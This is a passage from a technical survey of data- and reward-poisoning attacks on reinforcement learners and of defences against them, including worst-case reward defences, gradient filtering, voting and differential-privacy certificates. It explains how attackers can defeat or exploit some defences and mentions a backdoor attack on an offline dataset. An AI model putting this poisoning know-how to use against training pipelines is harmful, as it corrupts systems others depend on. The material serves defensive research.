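Hiding only the parameters offers less protection, since the black-box attack of Sun and colleagues still worked by using a substitute that shared the learner's experience. Keeping the experience private may therefore matter more than hiding the parameters, although the two studies differ in other ways. But anyone who poisons an online learner's data can usually see that experience.

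The strongest evidence against relying on non-differentiability is that some successful attacks, such as action evasion, never use a gradient.

A similar problem arose with image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against *adversarial examples*, images altered to fool a classifier that has already been trained. Seven of the defences seemed to work because they deprived attackers of useful gradients. The researchers adapted their attacks and broke six of the seven completely and one partially, reducing accuracy to 9% or less for the six and to 55% for the seventh.

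They found three ways in which defences hide gradients, and each has a counterpart in reinforcement learning:

- Some defences contain operations without a useful derivative, like the argmax in Q-learning. The attacker runs the real operation forwards but uses a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Using the approximation in both directions worked far less well or not at all. Softmax smoothing of a greedy learner, with a final test on the real greedy rule, follows the same idea.
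- Others add randomness, like PPO's shuffling. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Others run a long loop whose gradient vanishes or explodes, as can happen when an attacker unrolls many training steps. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

The analogy is limited because Athalye and colleagues attacked classifiers that were already trained, and could take up to 10,000 gradient steps on an image while checking the result against the real model. An online poisoner must commit to its changes before the learner updates, and often can test them only on an imitation of the learner. Hidden randomness may therefore protect a learner in training better than it protected those classifiers, but this is a conjecture.

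They also list signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradients, one of which is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them. This happened to PPO in Swimmer, where the rule-based attack of Xu and colleagues did far more damage than VA2C-P, which estimates a gradient. Tested only against VA2C-P, the learner would have looked fairly robust. A direct test of whether non-differentiability helps would run both kinds of attack on two learners that differ only in this respect, such as PPO with its clip and PPO with a smooth penalty.

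An update that is hard to differentiate can also hinder the defender. Tracing a learner's misbehaviour to particular training records requires the same derivative that the attacker wants. Even for a smoothed version of PPO, Liu and colleagues could only weakly predict the effects of removing records.

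## Learning methods that limit the damage

Filters fail when poisoned records look like clean ones. Another defense is to train on data that may include false records, using a method that limits how much those records can change the learner's policy.

### Working backwards from a known attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic designed the defence in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* for attacks like that of Ma and colleagues, which change the rewards only as much as they need to succeed. An attack succeeds if the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ beats every other deterministic policy by a margin $m$, as in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues. Here the margin is a difference in *score* $\rho$, which is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

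The learner sees only the poisoned rewards $\hat R$. It can work out the target policy, because that policy is the best one under $\hat R$. It then considers every reward function $R$ that the attack $\mathcal A$ would have turned into $\hat R$, and maximises its worst-case score:

$$\max_\pi \min_R\ \rho(\pi, R) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R = \mathcal A(R, \pi^\dagger, m).$$

Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that its score is the sum of $\psi^\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$. Let $\pi^\dagger_{s,a}$ be the neighbour of the target policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$. If this neighbour trails the target by more than $m$, the attacker had no reason to push it down. If it trails by exactly $m$, the attacker may have done so. The possible true rewards are therefore

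$$R = \hat R + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta} \alpha_{s,a}\big(\psi^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}\big), \qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0,$$

where $\Theta$ contains the pairs whose neighbour trails by exactly $m$. The numbers $\alpha_{s,a}$ can be as large as one likes, so the learner must choose a policy whose score none of these terms can lower. This gives a linear program:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \psi\cdot\hat R \quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi\cdot\big(\psi^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } (s,a)\in\Theta .$$

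The worst case is now $R = \hat R$, so the defended policy's true score is at least its score under the poisoned rewards. The learner can compute this lower bound.

Take the learner with one state and two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, and an attacker who wants the second action to win by 0.1. The cheapest attack changes each reward by 0.15, so the learner sees 0.85 and 0.95. The true rewards could be $0.85+\alpha$ and $0.95-\alpha$ for any $\alpha \ge 0$. If the learner takes the second action with probability $p$, its reward is

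$$0.85 + 0.1p + \alpha(1-2p).$$

The worst case is unbounded for any $p$ above one half, so the best choice is $p = 1/2$, a coin toss, which earns 0.90 whatever $\alpha$ is. An undefended learner would earn 0.80, so the defence recovers half the loss.

In a chain of four states, the defended policy had a true score of 0.03, compared with $-0.42$ for the target policy and 0.34 for the best one. But the defended policy is not guaranteed to beat the target. Banihashem and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can be when actions have little influence on which states the learner visits. When the condition behind this result fails, the defended policy can be arbitrarily worse than the target for some true reward functions.

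### When the attacker departs from the assumed attack

The learner usually does not know $m$, so it has to guess an upper limit. If the limit is too high and an attack took place, the learner loses nothing, because it finds the same pairs in $\Theta$. If the limit is too low, it adopts the target policy, just as it would without a defence. In the example, an attacker who knows that the learner allows for margins up to 0.2 can set a margin of 0.21 by changing each reward by 0.205 instead of 0.15.

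A very high limit is not safe either, because there is always a second-best policy that the learner might choose. Even with clean data, if two policies had true rewards of 0.85 and 0.95, the learner would pick either with equal probability and lose 0.05 on average.

Other departures invalidate the guarantee. For example, an attacker who changes only the second reward, from 0.8 to 1.1, leaves the same gap of 0.1 between the rewards. The learner chooses by coin toss and computes a guaranteed reward of 1.05, but earns 0.90 on average.

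An attacker can exploit the defence to make the learner do worse than it would without it. Suppose a good action is worth 1, the target action 0 and a bad action $-1$, and the attacker reports them as 0.49, 0.60 and 0.50. Only the bad action trails the target by exactly the smallest gap, so the learner assumes the attacker made that action look worse than it is and splits its choices evenly between the two. It earns $-0.5$ on average, whereas an undefended learner would choose the target and earn 0. This attack requires larger changes than the minimal attack, and the attacker may not be able to make them.

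Random noise in the rewards also hides which policies trail by exactly the margin. In tests with 9 and 18 states, noise added after the attack weakened the defence more than noise added before it, although the defended learner still beat the undefended one. Treating gaps within 0.1 of each other as equal, instead of within 0.0001, helped when the rewards were noisy but could lower the score when they were not.

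*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats choosing the defence's parameter as a repeated game against an attacker who adapts. Its algorithm, Exp3-DARP, chooses the parameter with Exp3, a standard method that gives more weight to options that have done well. Over $T$ rounds, the algorithm's total shortfall against the best fixed parameter value grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so with 100 times as many rounds, the shortfall per round is about ten times smaller. The learner can still do badly if every fixed value does badly.

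### Limiting what one episode can contribute

Other methods assume only that most episodes are clean. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) allow the attacker to know the environment and the algorithm, watch every step, and replace rewards and next states arbitrarily. The only limit is that it can corrupt at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes.

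No learner can fully avoid damage from such an attacker. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.505 and another gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.50 or 0.51. An attacker who alters 1% of episodes can make the 0.50 option look like the 0.51 option. The two cases then look the same to the learner, so whichever option it picks is wrong in one of them and loses 0.005 on average. If the choice fixes the rewards for the rest of the episode, the loss grows to $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, its return falls short of the best possible by at least this much. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall is 0.5, out of a highest possible return of 100.

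They study *natural policy gradient*, which fits the estimated returns $\hat Q_i$ to the scores of the actions by linear regression and adds the result to the parameters:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{\lVert w\rVert\le W}\ \sum_i \big(w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i) - \hat Q_i\big)^2, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \eta\,\hat w .$$

This method already has some protection. If the false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the learner ends within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best return, but the constants are large. In a table-based environment with two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and ideal starting states, the bound drops below the highest possible return of 10 only when the attacker poisons fewer than one episode in 2,000, even before counting the constants the theorem omits.

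Unlimited false rewards break this protection, because one huge number can dominate a squared error. *Filtered policy gradient* replaces the ordinary regression with SEVER, a robust method that works in rounds:

1. Fit the regression and compute the gradient that each sample contributes.
2. Subtract the average gradient and find the direction in which the remainders vary most.
3. Give each sample an outlier score, the square of its remainder in that direction.
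4. Stop if the average score is below a threshold. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, discard every sample at or above it, and fit again.

For example, suppose 99 clean samples contribute between 0 and 2 to a single parameter, with an average of 1, and a poisoned one contributes $-100$. The overall average is $-0.01$, so the poison reverses the update. The poisoned sample's outlier score is almost 10,000, while no clean sample scores much above 4. The random cutoff always removes the poisoned sample and has at most a 0.04% chance of removing any particular clean one. A poisoned contribution of $-1$ would pass as clean, but it would shift the average only from 1 to 0.98.

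With this filter, the distance from the best return is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ even when false rewards can be arbitrarily large, and the learner does not need to know $\varepsilon$. The bound shrinks slowly, by a factor of about 3 when the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, compared with 10 for the bound with limited rewards and 100 for the theoretical minimum. The proof assumes that Q values are linear in known features and that training starts from states that cover what the best policy visits. A version that explores for itself has a much weaker bound of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

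Zhang and colleagues then added the filter to TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, and tested the combination on six simulated robot tasks with three seeds each. The attacker altered 1% of episodes by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by a factor of up to 64. Plain TRPO failed in every task, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO on clean data. When the factor was 100, a simulated cheetah trained with plain TRPO learned to run backwards.

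The average reward signal would reverse only with a factor above 99, since the other 99% of episodes are unpoisoned. Plain TRPO probably failed at a factor of 64 because such large rewards also make the updates very noisy. In the Humanoid task, plain TRPO still learned well with factors of 1, 2 and 4, which is consistent with the theory for limited rewards.

This attack was easy to filter, and the filter detected it more reliably as the factor grew. The tests did not include poison designed to resemble clean gradients, which got past SEVER in the regression tests of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. Computation is another obstacle, because SEVER needs the gradient of every sample. A batch of 1,000 samples requires a matrix of 5 million numbers for a policy with 5,000 parameters, and a trillion for one with a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the same filter would protect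 PPO.

A filter of this kind cannot help if the attacker changes the training environment itself, because every episode is then poisoned. Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, tries to repair the policy afterwards. Several agents pool what they have learned about the structure of their environments. Each agent then uses this knowledge to infer the dynamics of the environment where it will be deployed, generates imagined trajectories and retrains on them. The method recovered poisoned policies in experiments, including on CartPole, but Xu does not bound the remaining damage.

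### Voting among separately trained policies

Robust estimation can also be applied to fixed datasets, but the theoretical results are less encouraging. Wu, Li and colleagues recount in *COPA* (2022) that earlier work on linear environments proved offline learners are strictly harder to protect than online ones. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that most such results bound the distance from an ideal policy that nobody can compute. A developer therefore cannot use them to calculate a bound for a particular learner.

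A *certificate* gives, for example, the number of trajectories an attacker could alter without changing the action in a given state. COPA obtains one by splitting the dataset. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of 50 parts using only the trajectory's own contents, such as the sum of all its pixel values. The learner trains one policy on each part, and the 50 policies vote on every action. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

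Suppose 40 policies vote to go forward and 10 vote to stop. Each changed vote narrows the lead by two, so going forward still wins 26 to 24 after 14 changes, and the fifteenth produces a tie. Replacing a trajectory can change two votes, because the old one leaves its part of the dataset and the new one may land in another. The action is therefore safe against seven replacements. Likewise, if up to seven trajectories in the dataset have already been replaced, the learner would have chosen the same action on clean data.

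The guarantee depends only on the policies' vote counts, so it holds however they are trained, even with an argmax, a clip or a thousand optimisation steps.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes from the last four steps. This helps when the right action rarely changes, as in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. The table gives results for a deep Q-learner in Freeway, Breakout and the driving simulation Highway. "Tolerated" is the average number of added or removed trajectories that cannot change an action.

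| Game | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, vote per step | Tolerated | Reward, vote over four steps | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 |

Voting reduced reward slightly in Freeway and not at all in Highway, at least when the policies voted afresh at each step. In Breakout the average reward fell by 38%, although ordinary training had a standard deviation of 117. The number of poisoned trajectories that voting can tolerate is tiny compared with the full datasets, which contain 121,892 trajectories in Freeway and 209,049 in Breakout. It cannot exceed half the number of policies, however much data there is. Splitting the data into more parts would raise this limit but leave each policy with less data.

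The method also multiplies the computation, because each of the 50 policies trained for as long as the single ordinary one. A variant that chooses how many past steps to count took 79 seconds to play an episode of Freeway instead of 2.5, and 108 seconds to play one of Breakout instead of 2.

A stable action does not guarantee a good return, because an attacker who changes one action can lead the learner into states where the votes are closer. COPA therefore also searches the tree of all trajectories that a given amount of poison could cause, and takes the lowest total reward. This works only if the environment is deterministic and the actions are discrete. The tree can also grow exponentially. If poisoning could lead to either of two actions in each of 20 states, there might be a million branches. Wu and colleagues stopped at 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, by which point even the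 clean policy had earned only about 4 and 2 points.

### Adding noise during training

Liu and colleagues avoid the tree by using *differential privacy*, a method developed to stop a trained model from revealing individual records. During training, the learner limits the size of the gradients and adds random noise to them, so that no record can have much influence. Let $M(D)$ be the random policy that results from dataset $D$. For every dataset $\check D$ that differs from $D$ in at most $r$ records or trajectories, and every set $S$ of policies, the training must satisfy

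$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\ell}\,\Pr[M(\check D)\in S] + \delta .$$

The privacy loss $\ell$ grows with $r$ and shrinks with more noise. The same inequality limits how much poison can lower the expected return. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, then

$$J(\check\pi) \ge e^{-\ell}\,\big(J(\pi) - b\,\delta\big).$$

For example, if $\delta$ is 0 and each altered trajectory adds 0.01 to $\ell$, the learner keeps at least half its expected return with up to 69 altered trajectories. The bound also covers random environments and continuous actions. If the learner treats each whole trajectory as one record, the bound also covers an attacker who interferes during data collection.

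Liu and colleagues certify actions by training 50 policies with different noise and letting them vote. Because of sampling error, with three actions and their 99.9% confidence level, they can conclude from even a unanimous vote only that training would produce that choice at least 85% of the time. The table compares their certificates with COPA's voting method on the same data, again for a deep Q-learner. The last two columns give the average number of changes that cannot alter an action.

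| Game | Training | Reward | Transitions tolerated | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
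| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |

In Freeway, noise tolerated almost six times as many poisoned trajectories as voting at a similar reward, but in Breakout it tolerated only slightly more. The effect of noise also depends on the learner. With C51, a relative of Q-learning that predicts a whole distribution of returns, the highest noise level in Breakout cut the reward from 389 to 103. The results also depend heavily on a recent way of accounting for privacy loss. With the older accounting, the number of poisoned trajectories tolerated in Breakout falls from 16.9 to 0.08.

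According to the abstract, performance falls by no more than half with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of this difference comes from the sizes of the datasets. In Freeway, Liu and colleagues used 976 trajectories, 7.17% of which is 70, while COPA used 121,892, 0.008% of which is about 10. In Breakout, the numbers are about 75 and 16. Counted in trajectories, the improvement is roughly sevenfold in Freeway and fivefold in Breakout, whereas the percentages differ by nearly a thousandfold. COPA also counts each replacement as two changes.

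In HalfCheetah, the certified minimum returns were well below the returns measured under simple attacks. Without poisoning, the return was 96.5 with ordinary training and 87.0 with noise added during training. With 10% of 2,000 trajectories poisoned, the certified minimum was 48.8, while the measured return was 79.7 when the rewards were replaced with random numbers and 68.5 when their signs were reversed. With 20% poisoned, the certified minimum was 23.2 and the return with reversed rewards was 61.0. These results do not show how close a better attack could bring the return to the certified minimum.

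The certificates may allow too little for sampling error. Liu and colleagues estimate the clean return from 500 test runs, then subtract 9% of the highest possible return as an allowance for this error. The formula for the allowance assumes independent runs, but these were ten runs of each of 50 policies, and runs of the same policy share its training noise. With only 50 independent runs, the allowance would be 28%.

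Both kinds of certificate cover less poisoned data than many attacks use if the attacker can choose individual transitions. The backdoor attack of Zhao and colleagues altered 5% of records, which would be 100,000 of the 2 million transitions in the Freeway dataset, while the transition-level certificate covers 160. The trajectory-level certificate covers 102 of 976 trajectories, which is over 10%, but an attacker who spreads the altered records across the dataset changes nearly every trajectory.

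### When no cheap attack exists

In some environments a standard learner needs no special defence, because the attacker would have to pay too much. For table-based Q-learners, Zhang and colleagues proved that reward changes below a certain size cannot succeed. For linear environments, the convex program of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues gives an exact test. With $d$ features $\phi$ and true rewards $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$, the attacker looks for false reward weights $\check\theta$ that solve

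$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{m,\ \check\theta}\quad & m\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\check\theta}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\check\theta}(s,a) + m \quad \text{for every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s),\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\check\theta = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta,\\
& \lVert\check\theta\rVert \le \sqrt d .
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints apply in every state that the target policy visits, and each step of the episode has its own set of weights. An attacker can induce the target policy with little poisoning exactly when the best margin is positive.

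A single decision with one feature illustrates the test. Let the feature be 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative, with $\theta = 0.6$, so that the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. The equality forces $\check\theta = 0.6$, which leaves a margin of $-0.3$. The attacker could still succeed by making the weight negative, since the target action would then look less bad than the alternative. But it would have to lower the target's reward by more than 0.3 every time the learner chose it, a total reduction of more than 3,000 over 10,000 episodes.

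If each action had its own feature, the attacker could lower the alternative action's reward without changing the target action's. Shared features protect only against a particular target policy, and the attacker may still be able to make the learner adopt another harmful one.

The proof covers attackers who know the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attacker who has to learn it. This attacker succeeds under further conditions, and the amount of tampering required grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ episodes. If the attacker finds no suitable rewards, the learner may still be vulnerable to a different method of attack.

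They tested the program on linear models learned from three simulated control tasks, with 100 models in each class and up to 20,000 episodes per model. The table shows how often the learner's final behaviour matched the prediction.

| Task | Attack succeeded where predicted | Attack failed where predicted |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

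The attack thus succeeded against between 7% and 12% of the models classed as robust. The training method also produced both vulnerable and robust models of the same task by chance. The test therefore measures a learned representation more than the task, so a developer would have to repeat it after every retraining.

### Which guarantees depend on the attack

The methods differ most in what they require of the attacker:

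| Method | Assumption about the attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case defence, Banihashem and colleagues | smallest reward change for one target policy, with a margin below the learner's limit | true score at least the score under poisoned rewards |
| Exp3-DARP, Nika and colleagues | adaptive reward poisoning | close to the best fixed setting of the defence |
| Filtered policy gradient, Zhang and colleagues | any false rewards and next states, in a small share of episodes | return near the best, in linear environments |
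| Voting, Wu and colleagues | any changes to a limited number of trajectories | same action, or a minimum reward in short deterministic episodes |
| Noisy training, Liu and colleagues | any changes to a limited number of records or trajectories | same action or a minimum expected return, with high probability |
| Linear test, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | false rewards for one target policy, at a cost that grows more slowly than training | the target policy does not take over |

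The guarantees for filtered policy gradient, voting and noisy training hold whether the attacker computed the poison by estimating a gradient from repeated runs of the update, unrolling the training steps or picking changes at random. A certificate gives a lower bound on the stability radius, whereas the attack that Sun and colleagues use to estimate the radius gives an upper bound, because a successful attack shows that the radius is no larger than the change it used.

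Voting suits learners with non-differentiable updates best, because filtering and added noise both work on gradients or regressions inside the training algorithm. But COPA's proof applies to a fixed dataset. In online training, one poisoned episode changes the policy that collects all the later ones, so splitting up the recorded episodes afterward would not confine the damage to one part. A developer could instead run 50 online learners in separate copies of the environment and let them vote. Poison in one copy could change only one vote, but the learners would need 50 times as much experience, and an attacker who could reach every copy would defeat this defense.
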